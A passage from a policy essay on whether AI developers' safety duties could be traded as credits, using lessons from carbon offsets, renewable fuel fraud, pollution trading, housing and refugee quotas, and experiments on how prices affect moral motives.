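If only 16 per cent of safety credits represented new work, 2.4 of the 15 units that A sold would be new. The authority could require B to buy about six credits for every unit it skipped, or 94 credits for 15 units. But a single discount would apply equally to good and bad credits, so developers who had to spend money on extra work would leave the market, while those selling work they had already planned would stay.

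The American forest projects suffered from this kind of selection. The rules often set the baseline at the region's average carbon per hectare. The owners who joined had logged less than average for decades, so they could earn credits without changing anything. In AI, the first developers to offer credits would probably be those that already have large safety teams.

The wind farms had a different problem. Their income from credits was usually small compared with their income from electricity, so it was unlikely to determine whether anyone built them. A few million dollars' worth of safety credits might make just as little difference to a developer that spends billions on computing.

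The trouble with cookstoves was mostly measurement. Project developers could choose favourable assumptions and relied on occasional surveys in which people may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. In a randomised trial in India, 40 per cent of the households that received an efficient stove kept using the old one as well, and the trial found no significant drop in their use of firewood. The crediting method that metered fuel or stove use directly had the lowest risk of issuing too many credits. Compute logs could similarly measure how much safety research a developer ran, but not whether it did any good.

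The figures are rough, and the projects are not a random sample of the market. The result for wind comes from one study, and both forest-management studies looked at a single Californian set of rules. Two research teams assessed the same 26 deforestation projects and put the share of credits that were real at 10.5 and 18.5 per cent. Probst and colleagues think their overall figure may be too high, because it leaves out problems such as forests that later burn down. But even if the true share were twice their figure, two thirds of the credits would still represent no real cut in emissions.

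### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

The HFC-23 projects have the best score in the table, but they also show the most worrying way a credit can go wrong. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying it. Most had no other reason to destroy it, so the destruction itself was probably additional, but the factories could also control how much of the waste they made.

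The rules gave credit for waste up to 3 per cent of refrigerant output, or up to the plant's own lowest annual percentage from a past base period if that was lower. A plant that produced less waste than this earned fewer credits. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined 163 monitoring reports and found that most plants ran exactly at the limit or just above it, although their waste had varied much more before the scheme. Two plants produced much less waste during periods when they could earn no credits because they had used up their annual allowance, and one of them got down to 1.1 per cent. Another plant cut or stopped production when it reached its allowance, then started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

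Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant. It produces 110 tonnes of HFC-23 if its by-product rate is 1.1 per cent, and 300 tonnes if the rate is 3 per cent. If it runs at the higher rate and earns credits for destroying all 300 tonnes, it has made an extra 190 tonnes of the gas just to earn credits for destroying it.

Carbon Market Watch is a campaign group, but the peer-reviewed paper *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) also found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when it earned them nothing. According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), a United Nations panel confirmed that the rules had major loopholes, and the scheme's board suspended them in 2010. The board later revised the rules, but Probst and colleagues report that most plants never applied the new version, because demand for credits had collapsed and the plants had stopped issuing them.

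### Compute, papers or risk

The HFC-23 case is a stronger objection to measured risk reduction than to any other unit for safety credits, even though the credits are meant to reduce risk. Suppose assessors estimate a developer's risk of causing a catastrophe at 1 per cent a month, and better monitoring lowers it to 0.7 per cent. The developer earns credits for 0.3 percentage points. If it had first let the risk rise to 1.2 per cent, it would have earned credits for 0.5 points and ended at the same 0.7 per cent. A developer whose risk had been 0.7 per cent all along would earn nothing.

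A common baseline of 1 per cent would remove the reward for becoming more dangerous first. But it would also give the careful developer credits for precautions it was taking anyway, and a careless developer could buy them. The authority would have to either accept this lack of additionality or use a baseline that developers could manipulate.

Nobody can yet measure these risks precisely enough, either. The AI Futures Project, which would eventually like regulation to be based on risk estimates, notes that a recent outside assessment by METR contained no numerical estimates. It also worries that focusing on near-term risk would mean neglecting long-run research. Probst and colleagues suggest that carbon schemes could exclude projects whose effects nobody can separate from other influences on emissions. By that standard, measured risk reduction would not qualify today.

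Published results are easier to inspect, since other researchers can read and try to repeat them. But if each paper earns a credit, a team can split one study into five papers. It may also leave a failed experiment unpublished, even though publishing it would have saved others from repeating it. And some valuable safety work should stay secret, such as a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards. A panel could score papers for quality, but it may take years to see whether a method works, and the buyer needs its credits before then. The authority might issue half the credits on publication and the rest after another laboratory reproduces the result.

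Compute used for safety research is the easiest unit to count, because auditors could use the same logs that they need for a cap. But it measures effort rather than what the research finds. A team that learns from 5 units of compute what another learns from 15 would earn a third as many credits, and work done mostly by people, such as reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, would earn hardly any. Developers could also earn credits by running pointless experiments on machines that would otherwise be idle.

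Counting compute and requiring developers to publish their work is probably the least bad of these options. The amount of work would be hard to hide, and competitors could see what it produced. But this approach works much better for a minimum that each developer must meet itself than for a market, where developers could sell credits for useless work.

### Who pays for a worthless credit

American renewable fuel law has used several liability rules. Oil refiners and importers must hand in credits each year to show they have supported a certain amount of renewable fuel. Producers create the credits when they make the fuel, and refiners can buy the credits without buying the fuel.

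Some sellers made no fuel. The owner of Clean Green Fuels sold more than 32 million credits for about \$9 million without producing or importing any, according to EPA's *Civil Enforcement of the Renewable Fuel Standard Program*. A court sentenced him to more than 12 years in prison and ordered him to pay about \$42 million to over 20 companies. EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Must Improve Controls and Integrate Its Information System* (2023) counted nearly 339 million fraudulent credits from 13 companies, with sales of about \$87 million. That is small compared with the 25 billion credits that companies traded in 2022 alone, but it includes only the fraud that the agency had documented.

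The EPA doesn't certify the credits and warns buyers to beware. If a credit proves invalid, the buyer may have to replace it at its own expense, and 68 buyers also paid about \$8.1 million in penalties. Harsh as this is for a buyer that acted in good faith, it gives buyers a reason to check. Suppose a doubtful safety credit costs \$1 million and has a 30 per cent chance of being worthless, a sound one costs \$1.4 million, and a replacement would cost \$2 million. For a buyer that is liable, the expected cost of the doubtful credit is

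$$1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.6$$

million dollars, so it buys the sound one. A buyer without liability would choose the doubtful one and save \$400,000.

Buyer liability did not stop the fraud. The Inspector General concluded that the buyers had either checked too little or known about the fraud and bought anyway. The scandals also made it harder for small, honest producers to sell their credits. In a market for safety credits, cautious buyers might likewise buy from large, familiar companies rather than from a university group that did better work.

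In 2014 the EPA set up a voluntary programme in which outside auditors verify credits. The producers choose and pay the auditors. One auditor, Genscape, verified more than 71 million credits that turned out to be fraudulent. Its staff had noticed trucks that seemed to be carrying finished fuel back into a plant as raw material, but Genscape accepted assurances from the head of one producer. Genscape said it had acted in good faith and that the producers had misled it too. The EPA ordered it to replace more than 69 million credits, and after an appeal the two settled on 24 million. The government's computer system also failed to catch obvious errors. The Inspector General's team registered a fictional producer with no capacity to make fuel, and the system let it create 1,000 credits.

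The federal rule on invalid credits, eCFR's *Replacement requirements for invalidly generated RINs*, puts the duty to replace them on the producer first. If the producer fails to, the duty passes to the refiner or other party that owns the credits. For one class of verified credits, it passes to the auditor instead.

A safety-credit scheme could improve on this by requiring the seller to replace a bad credit, then the certifier if the seller failed, and the buyer only if both failed. Sellers and certifiers would need insurance or a deposit, since the seller of a fraudulent credit may have spent the money by the time anyone finds out. The buyer should remain liable because the safety obligation was originally its own. The authority should also assign the certifiers and pay them from a fee on all sales, so that no seller could choose a lenient one.

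Replacement works fairly well for fuel, because a gallon of renewable fuel next year does about as much good as a gallon this year, but safety work often has a deadline. If B skips 15 units of testing before it releases a model, 15 units of someone else's research a year later can't undo any harm the model has done. Buyers should therefore not be allowed to cut their own safety work until the certifier has approved the credit.

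### Work that helps every developer

Even if a credit represents real safety work that would not otherwise have been done, buying it can leave the buyer's own systems less safe. Suppose developer A sells credits to developer B. If A develops and publishes a better method for detecting deception in AI models, B can use it too. But if A tests its own new model for dangerous abilities, repairs that model's safeguards or protects it from theft, the work does little for anyone B's model might harm.

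Let $s$ be the fraction of A's safety work that is as useful for B's systems as B's own work would be. Suppose the credits are fully additional, so that both developers would spend 25 units without the sale, and A spends 40 and B spends 10 with it. The protection of B's systems then changes from $25 + 25s$ to $10 + 40s$, a loss of

$$15(1 - s).$$

If all of A's safety work carries over to B's systems, they lose no protection. If 80 per cent does, they lose the equivalent of 3 units. If A's work protects only A's own model, they lose all 15.

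If A would have spent 40 units anyway, B's protection falls from $25 + 40s$ to $10 + 40s$. The loss is 15 for any $s$, because B could already use A's published work for free. Credits for an excellent paper that A would have published anyway would therefore harm B's users as much as credits for repairs to A's own model.

The case for safety credits is strongest for research that helps everyone but that no developer would fund alone. A company pays the full cost of such work while its rivals share the benefit, so it will tend to do too little. Examples might include repeating another laboratory's experiments or maintaining safety tests that all developers can use. Outside groups may be better sellers of this work than rival developers, because outside groups often can't do it without new money or compute.

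Even when developers share a safety method, someone still has to apply it to each model. A test that detects deception in A's model may miss it in B's, which was trained differently, and B can find that out only by running the test on its own model.

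## Duties that should not be tradable

Some, but not all, of a developer's safety duties should be inalienable, the legal term for rights and duties that their holder may not sell or transfer. For example, if a developer could pay to avoid testing its own model, the people that model might harm would still be exposed to the risk.

### Property, liability and inalienability

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways the law protects an entitlement. An entitlement is the law's decision about who wins when interests conflict, as when a factory wants to pollute and its neighbours want clean air.

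- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without asking, but must pay a value that a court or official sets.
- Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it, even to a willing buyer.

The same thing can be protected by a property rule, a liability rule or an inalienability rule, depending on the situation. A homeowner can refuse to sell to a neighbour, but a government that needs the land for a road can take it and pay compensation. If the owner is drunk, the law may block the sale.

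Suppose the people at risk from B's model are entitled to have B test it before release. A property rule would require B to buy each person's consent before skipping the tests, which is impossible. A liability rule would let B skip the tests and pay damages for any harm. That could work for a fault that costs customers money, but not for one that kills more people than B could ever compensate. An inalienability rule would require B to run the tests.

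A safety credit doesn't fit any of these rules. The buyer pays the seller, but the seller doesn't hold the entitlement from which the buyer wants to be released. The people who lose protection receive neither the price they would have asked for giving up that protection nor damages.

### Why the law forbids some sales

For AI, the most important reason to bar trades is harm to third parties. In one of Calabresi and Melamed's examples, a landowner sells to a polluter and the neighbours' land loses value. The neighbours could in theory pay the owner not to sell, but there are too many of them to organise, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The state could instead tax the sale by the amount of the harm. But if that tax would be high enough to stop every such sale, a ban would have the same effect, and the state wouldn't have to calculate the harm.

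Suppose B would save \$10 million by skipping its tests, and the tests would cut the chance of a \$100 billion disaster by one in a thousand. Skipping them adds \$100 million in expected harm, so B would run the tests rather than pay a tax of that amount. An order to run the tests would have the same result, and nobody would have to defend the one-in-a-thousand estimate.

Calabresi and Melamed also discuss harms that nobody can price objectively, such as the distress people feel when others sell themselves into slavery. They think the state must either ignore such a harm or forbid the sale. Existential risk is somewhat similar, since any price put on humanity's survival would be arbitrary.

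Another reason is unequal bargaining. *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, a later essay by the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, discusses objections to "desperate exchanges", which people accept only because their alternatives are bad. In a broader account, *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), the philosopher Debra Satz asks whether a market exploits someone's vulnerability, whether the people affected can understand and speak for their own interests, and whether it does extreme harm to individuals or to society. Two frontier developers trading credits are hardly desperate, but the public is in a weaker position because nobody asks it about the sale and it usually can't see the test results.

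The third reason is what a duty means to the people it is owed to. In *Market-Inalienability*, Radin (1987) distinguished personal property, which has become part of someone's identity, from fungible property, which its owner could exchange for money without loss. She rejected the view that anything people are willing to buy and sell should in principle be for sale. Compute fits the fungible category well, because one chip-hour is much like another. The distinction fits a company's duties less well, since a company has no personal identity for a sale to damage, but the people it owes them to do. A hospital that trusts a developer to warn it about faults has not received an equivalent if another developer warns a different hospital.

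Calabresi and Melamed also caution that a ban on sales always makes somebody richer, whatever its stated purpose. A ban on safety credits would favour developers that already have large safety teams, because smaller rivals would have to build their own. Some duties should still not be tradable, but regulators should be suspicious when a leading developer asks for a long list of them.

### If it may be done for free

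Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend markets against most of these objections in *Markets without Limits* (2016). According to a summary published by Georgetown University, their slogan is that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. They presume that voluntary trades that benefit both sides are permissible unless someone gives a good reason against them.

*Markets without Symbolic Limits* answers objections to what a market expresses by arguing that the meaning of money is a social convention, and that such a convention may need to change when it stands in the way of a useful market. This would be a strong reply if safety credits made everyone safer and the only complaint was that they looked bad.

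But their principle does not support trading duties owed to other people. If B releases its model untested and A, as a favour, runs extra tests on its own model, B's users are just as exposed as if B had paid A. The swap is wrong even when it is free, so the principle gives no reason to allow it for money.

Brennan and Jaworski's own example supports the same conclusion. Someone who has promised to give a guitar away can't sell it without breaking the promise, although there is nothing wrong with selling guitars. They call this an incidental limit on markets. Similarly, companies may sell testing services, and B may hire one to examine its model, but B has already promised the tests, in effect, to the people its model could harm.

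The principle permits other trades. Suppose A and B take turns, a year at a time, maintaining a public set of safety tests. A could do B's year as a favour without making anyone worse off, so B may also pay A to do it. Asking whether a swap would be acceptable for free is therefore a useful check on any proposed credit. The check doesn't settle which free swaps are acceptable, and lawmakers have had to decide that in several fields.

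### Water pollution: a minimum that nobody can buy

Under American water pollution law, every factory and sewage works must meet uniform national limits based on what pollution-control technology can achieve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Water Quality Trading Policy*. Where those limits would still leave a river too dirty, regulators set stricter ones for the plants that discharge into it.

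Under EPA's *Final Water Quality Trading Policy* (2003), a plant can use credits to meet the stricter limits that protect water quality. It can't use them to meet technology-based limits unless federal regulations expressly allow it, as they do for some steelworks, which may trade between their own outfalls. Suppose a plant discharges 100 units, the technology-based limit is 60, and a limit of 40 is needed to protect the river. The plant must cut 40 units itself and can buy credits for the other 20.

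The policy restricts that second layer too. Trades should stay within one watershed or another defined area, so that the water gets cleaner where the buyer pollutes. A purchase must not harm a drinking-water supply. EPA did not support trading in toxic substances that persist and build up in living things, except possibly in a few pilot projects. If a seller fails to deliver, the buyer must meet the limit that would have applied without the trade.

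EPA expected nitrogen trading among Connecticut's sewage works to save more than \$200 million. But GAO's *Water Pollution* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, found that eleven states had programmes for trading nutrient credits and that few polluters had used them. A strict minimum leaves less to trade, although the watershed rule also limits the number of possible trading partners.

### Mercury: a cap that ignored where the poison landed

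In 2005 the EPA tried to let coal-fired power stations trade permits for mercury, a poison that builds up in fish and can damage the brains of fetuses and infants. The plan capped emissions at 38 tons a year from 2010 and 15 tons from 2018. Morales (2009) reports in *New Jersey v. Environmental Protection Agency* that at least 16 states chose not to take part.

The first cap would have had no effect by itself. EPA projected emissions of 31 tons in 2010 even if 99 per cent of generating units installed no mercury controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Mercury Rules* (2008). Companies could also save unused permits. If emissions had stayed at 31 tons, companies would have saved 7 tons of permits a year, or 56 tons by the start of 2018, nearly four times the new annual cap. EPA projected emissions of 24.3 tons in 2020, and the full cut would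 have come only after 2025. According to Morales, the plant-by-plant standards that EPA had proposed as an alternative would have cut emissions by an estimated 55 per cent within three years.

Opponents also objected that a power station could buy permits and keep contaminating the lakes around it. EPA replied that its analysis predicted no such "hotspots", but it defined them narrowly. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Monitoring Needed to Assess Impact of EPA's Clean Air Mercury Rule* (2006) explains that a lake counted only if power stations alone pushed the mercury in its fish above 0.3 milligrams per kilogram. If power stations contributed 0.25 and other sources 0.2, the fish would be over the limit at 0.45, but the lake wouldn't count.

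The Inspector General found gaps in EPA's emissions data and uncertainty about how mercury reacts in the air and changes in water. Without better monitoring, hotspots could form unnoticed. EPA agreed that it needed more monitoring and said its definition would not prevent it from tightening the rule later.

A federal appeals court struck the scheme down in February 2008 on grounds other than hotspots. In *State of New Jersey, et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), the D.C. Circuit held that EPA had unlawfully removed power stations from the list of sources subject to the strict rules for hazardous pollutants. EPA could remove them only after finding that every source in the category kept its emissions low enough to protect public health with an ample margin of safety, and it conceded that it had never made this finding. The trading scheme depended on the removal, so it was invalid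 too.

The case therefore does not rule out all trading of permits for poisons, but the finding that EPA skipped concerns each plant, not the national average. Under the law, one plant with dangerous emissions was enough to keep the whole category under the strict rules, however clean the others were. The Congressional Research Service concluded that those rules did not appear to allow cap-and-trade. EPA set plant-by-plant limits a few years later.

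### Housing: suburbs that paid cities to build

New Jersey's highest court ruled in 1975 and 1983 that every town had to allow its fair share of housing for people with low and moderate incomes. In 1985 the legislature let a town transfer up to half of this obligation to another town in the same region by paying for the homes there. A suburb that owed 200 homes could provide 100 and pay a city to build or repair the other 100.

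The state's highest court upheld the law in 1986, and towns used these agreements to transfer thousands of homes, mostly from suburbs to poorer cities. The legislature abolished the transfers in 2008. Housing advocates had argued that they let wealthy towns keep poor families out and concentrated poverty in places that were already poor. Some city officials defended the payments, which funded repairs to occupied homes.

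Both sides had a point, because they were describing different duties. If the aim was to increase the number of decent affordable homes in the region, a repaired flat in Newark could count as much as a new one in a suburb. But the court's rulings were about suburbs that used their zoning powers to exclude people. A family that wanted to live near a suburb's schools and jobs gained nothing from a flat elsewhere, so the transfers met the required number of homes without serving the purpose of the rulings. The bargaining was also unequal, since a city short of money could hardly refuse.

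### Refugees: quotas that countries could sell

The legal scholar Peter Schuck proposed in 1997 that countries agree on refugee quotas, based mainly on national wealth, and then trade them. A rich country with a quota of 10,000 could take in 4,000 refugees and pay another country to protect the other 6,000. Schuck hoped that this would protect more people than the existing system, in which most refugees stay in poor countries bordering their own.

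Critics, including Deborah Anker, Joan Fitzpatrick and Andrew Shacknove in a reply published the next year, objected to treating refugees as commodities and to letting rich states pay to keep them away. The refugees also had no say in where they went. Later proposals by the economists Jesús Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Hillel Rapoport tried to fix this by matching refugees with countries based on the preferences of both.

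No group of countries has adopted Schuck's market. The European Union came closest in 2024, when it agreed that member states could either take in asylum seekers from countries under pressure or pay €20,000 per person. This resembles the \$300 fee of the American Civil War more than hiring a substitute, because a payment doesn't guarantee that another country takes in one more person.

Distinguishing between two duties resolves some of the disagreement. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a state must not send a refugee back to persecution. It owes this duty to the particular person at its border and can't fulfil it by helping somebody else. But a state doesn't owe its share of resettling people from distant camps to any particular refugee, so trading that share is easier to defend, provided that the people who move are as safe in the new place and have some choice about the move.

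### A test for safety duties

These cases suggest three questions about a duty. If the answer to any of them is yes, the duty should stay with the developer.

1. Would the same work done elsewhere fail to protect the same people from the same danger?
2. Would a failure be irreversible?
3. Does the developer owe the duty to people who can be identified?

The watershed rule and the mercury hotspots are reasons to ask the first question. The words "from the same danger" are needed because two frontier models could both endanger everyone on Earth, and A's precautions protect B's potential victims only from A's model.

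The second question follows from the limits of liability rules, since neither damages nor a replacement credit can undo a catastrophe. The third comes from the examples of the refugee at the border and the promised guitar.

| Duty | Does work elsewhere fail to protect against the same danger? | Is failure irreversible? | Is it owed to identifiable people? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Not tradable |
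| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Not tradable |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Sometimes | Often, to those affected | Not tradable |
| Ability to shut a system down | Yes | Possibly | Rarely | Not tradable |
| Funding shared research | No, if the results are public | Rarely | No | Tradable |
| Compute use | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | No | Partly tradable |

Model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the system. Trading the duty to secure them would be especially damaging because thieves can choose their target. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the weights of either of two developers, A and B. A then tightens its security and sells the resulting credits to B, so that A's risk falls to 2 per cent and B's rises to 18. The average is still 10 per cent, but an attacker who goes after B now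 has an 18 per cent chance of success.

Incident reporting is the clearest case of a duty that should not be tradable. If developer B's model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital learns nothing from an extra report by developer A about A's own model. The ability to shut systems down should not be tradable either, because A's ability to switch off its own systems doesn't help when B's are out of control.

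A developer can still hire help with these duties. B can pay a specialist to test B's model or guard B's data centre, and B's users get the protection they are owed. A credit is different because the work is done on another company's system.

### Cases the test leaves open

The answers for compute use depend on the use, which can be anything from answering customers' emails to training a system that could cause a catastrophe. For ordinary uses, the answer to all three questions is usually no. For the most dangerous runs, the answer to the second question is yes. This supports the earlier proposal that approvals of developers and large runs should be impossible to sell, while approved developers could trade compute within those limits.

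The second question is more useful in a narrower form: would the authority discover that a credit was worthless only after the harm was done? A strict reading would also forbid trade in shared research, because almost any safety research might turn out to be what would have prevented a catastrophe. Under the narrower reading, the answer is usually no if a certifier has checked published research before the buyer relies on it, but it may be yes if the credit is a promise of research next year.

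The first question is harder to answer when developers share technology. If A and B both adapt the same freely available model, B can learn something about its own version from A's tests of the original. But further training can remove safeguards or add abilities, so B still has to test what it changed. The test for tradability doesn't determine how much B can safely leave out, which is a technical judgement.

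It is also unclear who counts as identifiable. A developer knows the names of its business customers but not of the people who might die in a pandemic that its model helped to start. It would be odd if those people had a weaker claim because there were more of them and nobody could list them in advance. The third question should therefore only add protection, so answering no to it shouldn't make a duty tradable if the answers to the first two count against trading.

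### Who must perform these duties now

Existing law mostly matches the table. Under the EU AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Regulators presume that a model carries such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenue above \$500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements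 but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

All three laws place these duties on the company responsible for the model. None appears to let a company meet them with another company's surplus, though companies may use outside evaluators. An insurer or business partner may agree to cover a developer's losses, but the developer still has the duty.

The EU's code of practice for these models comes closest to giving credit for earlier work. It lets a developer do less testing of a new model if the developer can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, and knows the assessed model in enough detail to compare the two. The developer needs evidence about the new model's safety, so paying for the earlier assessment would not be enough.

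California's approach leaves more room for dispute because developers write their own frameworks. A developer might write one that substitutes another company's test results for its own. That would be hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires developers to describe how they assess their own models, but an explicit ban would be safer.

The three laws cover the other duties less fully. An earlier Californian bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 has no such requirement. The EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to stop certain high-risk systems, but that rule has not yet taken effect. None of the three laws requires developers to fund shared research or caps how much compute they use. A law would have to create those two duties before developers could trade them.

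### Twenty units of its own and five to trade

A mixed rule could have two layers, as American water law does. In the earlier example, developers A and B each had 100 units of compute and had to spend 25 on safety. The authority could require each developer to spend 20 of those 25 on the safety of its own systems and make only the other 5 tradable. Those 5 would go to research that every developer can use, and a developer could either do that research itself or buy credits for it.

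Suppose, as before, that A would spend 40 units anyway and B would do only what the rules require. Suppose also, as the worst case, that A can sell as much of its surplus as the rules allow.

| Units spent on safety | No trade | All 25 tradable | 20 fixed, 5 tradable |
|---|---|---|---|
| By A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| By B | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 50 | 60 |

With a fixed minimum, if A sells work it would have done anyway, total safety work falls by 5 units instead of 15. If the tradable part is $t$, each buyer can reduce the total by at most $t$, however badly the authority judges additionality. This limit is the main advantage of a fixed minimum, because it holds even if nobody knows what A secretly planned.

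The minimum also reduces the savings from trading. If a unit of safety work costs A \$1 million and B \$3 million, each unit that A really adds on B's behalf saves \$2 million. Cutting the trade from 15 units to 5 therefore lowers the savings from \$30 million to \$10 million, though much of the lost savings would have come from letting B neglect its own systems.

Requiring developers to spend compute on safety would not be enough. B could spend its 20 units on easy tests and leave its weights unguarded, and reporting an incident uses hardly any compute. The four duties marked "not tradable" would have to apply in full, however much compute a developer had spent on safety. A small developer with 10 units of compute would owe only 2 units of work on its own systems, but it would have to run all the required tests even if they took more than 2 units.

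The seller may also discover that it needs the work it has sold. Porat and Sugarman (2019), in *Limited Inalienability Rules*, propose a compromise between free sale and a ban, in which the holder of an entitlement may transfer it and later revoke the transfer without penalty. For safety credits, A could cancel the sale and refund B if a new problem in A's own model required the researchers and compute A had promised. B would then have to do the 5 units itself before releasing its next model. An unlimited right to revoke would let A cancel whenever somebody offered a better price, so A should have to show the authority a safety reason.

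The split between 20 non-tradable units and 5 tradable ones is only an illustration. The tradable part should be no larger than the amount of useful shared research, so if that came to 10 units, the rule could be 15 non-tradable and 10 tradable. With only a few frontier developers and 5 tradable units each, trade might be as rare as in most of the water programmes. The authority could then let developers meet the tradable part by donating compute to outside research groups, which would not require a market price or a seller with a surplus.

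## Experiments on whether prices weaken moral motives

A non-tradable minimum limits the damage when developer A sells safety work it would have done anyway. But that calculation assumed that A would keep doing 40 units of safety work, 15 more than the rules require, regardless of the credit price. A may do the extra work because its staff think it is right. If selling credits turned that work into a business, A might stop doing it when the price fell.

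People who worry that markets erode morals may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs different evidence:

- A price can replace a moral motive. Someone who used to hold back because an act was wrong now asks only whether it is worth the money.
- A market can spread responsibility until nobody feels it. Each trader reasons that somebody else would have made the sale.
- The effect can outlast the price. When the authority abolishes the charge, the old motive doesn't come back.

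The size of the price also matters. Suppose that moral reluctance deters someone as much as a charge of $m$ would, and that a price of $p$ destroys a fraction $k$ of the reluctance. The total deterrent then changes from $m$ to

$$(1-k)m + p,$$

so the price backfires if $p < km$. If $m$ is 3 and $k$ is one half, a price of 1 lowers the deterrent from 3 to 2.5, but a price of 2 raises it to 3.5. If the authority then drops the price and the reluctance doesn't recover, the deterrent is only 1.5. An experiment in which a small fine backfires therefore doesn't show that a large one would.

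### Late parents in Haifa

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how often parents were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began charging a fine of 10 shekels (a little under \$3) per child when parents were ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later they dropped the fine without explanation, and the counting went on for another four weeks. The other four centres never introduced a fine.

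| Late collections per centre per week | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | All twelve weeks of the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled where parents were fined for it, and stayed high after the fine ended. The researchers offer two main kinds of explanation and say they can't tell from their data which is right. One is about norms. Parents may have seen the teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour they shouldn't abuse, and then felt free to buy as much lateness as they wanted once it had a price.

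The other explanation doesn't involve a moral motive. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually exclude their child if they were late too often. When the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst they faced was a 10-shekel charge. They still knew this after the fine ended, which would explain why they didn't go back to being punctual.

If the second explanation is right, the remedy is fairly simple. The authority should make clear that developers can face penalties worse than a payment. For example, a developer that repeatedly exceeds its permits could lose its approval to train large models.

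Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres with the same fine, this time recording each family separately. Lateness rose again, and further after the fine ended. The largest increases came from families that had often been late before. The fine seems to have most affected people whose sense of obligation was already weak.

These two studies are also the main field evidence that the effect outlasts the price, but one followed parents for only four weeks after the fine ended and the other for only three. Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst (2004), in *The Price of a Price*, show in theory how the damage could last. In their model, everyone, including egoists, wants social approval. Paying people to contribute can reduce contributions, and withdrawing the payment may reduce them further because the norm has gone. The model is a reason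 to take lasting damage seriously, but it doesn't establish how long the effect would last in practice.

Other evidence suggests that fines can reduce lateness. In online surveys that described the day-care situation, people said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would return to their old habits when it ended. These predictions are weaker evidence than what the parents in Haifa did. But Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, actually began fining late parents in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d’une sanction* that late collections across its 32 centres fell from about 159 a month to 96.

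They credit the design of the fine. The town consulted parents first and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. It charged more for longer delays and higher incomes, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. There was no comparison group, so some other change in 2013 may explain the result. But parents in the French town had been late for only about 0.6 per cent of collections, against roughly 5 per cent in Haifa, so they probably had a stronger norm of punctuality, and the fine apparently didn't destroy that moral motive.

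### Paying people to live near nuclear waste

In a 1997 paper, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported asking Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, with and without compensation. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent when compensation was offered in one survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent in another of 206. The amount offered made no difference.

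*The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger, 1996), an earlier paper from the same research, concludes that people rejected the money as a bribe and that the offer weakened their public spirit. The answers were hypothetical, since nobody received any money. A generous offer might also make people think a site is dangerous, although Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought this explanation unlikely.

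This study is more relevant to how permit revenue should be spent than to how developers would behave. If an authority auctions permits and sends cash to the countries exposed to the risk, their citizens may see the cash as a bribe and become less willing to accept the scheme. This is another reason to spend the revenue first on auditors and testing facilities in those countries.

### Mice, vaccines and the excuse that someone else would trade

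Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013) reports an experiment in which participants could take €10 or save the life of a laboratory mouse that would otherwise have been killed. When they decided alone, 45.9 per cent took the money. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that version, 72.2 per cent of sellers were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the share was 75.9 per cent.

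Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, point out that this comparison changes the number of decisions as well as the setting. The people who decided alone did so once, but the traders bargained for ten rounds, and Falk and Szech used the lowest price each seller accepted in any round. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of giving in during each round has about a 40 per cent chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds.

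Bartling and colleagues therefore tested four conditions, with about 100 decision-makers in each. Participants decided either alone or in a market, and either once or ten times. They could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. In a separate group, 61 of 62 people expected others to see taking the money as inappropriate. The experiment reproduced the original difference between one decision alone and ten rounds of trading, but the difference was explained by repetition rather than by the market.

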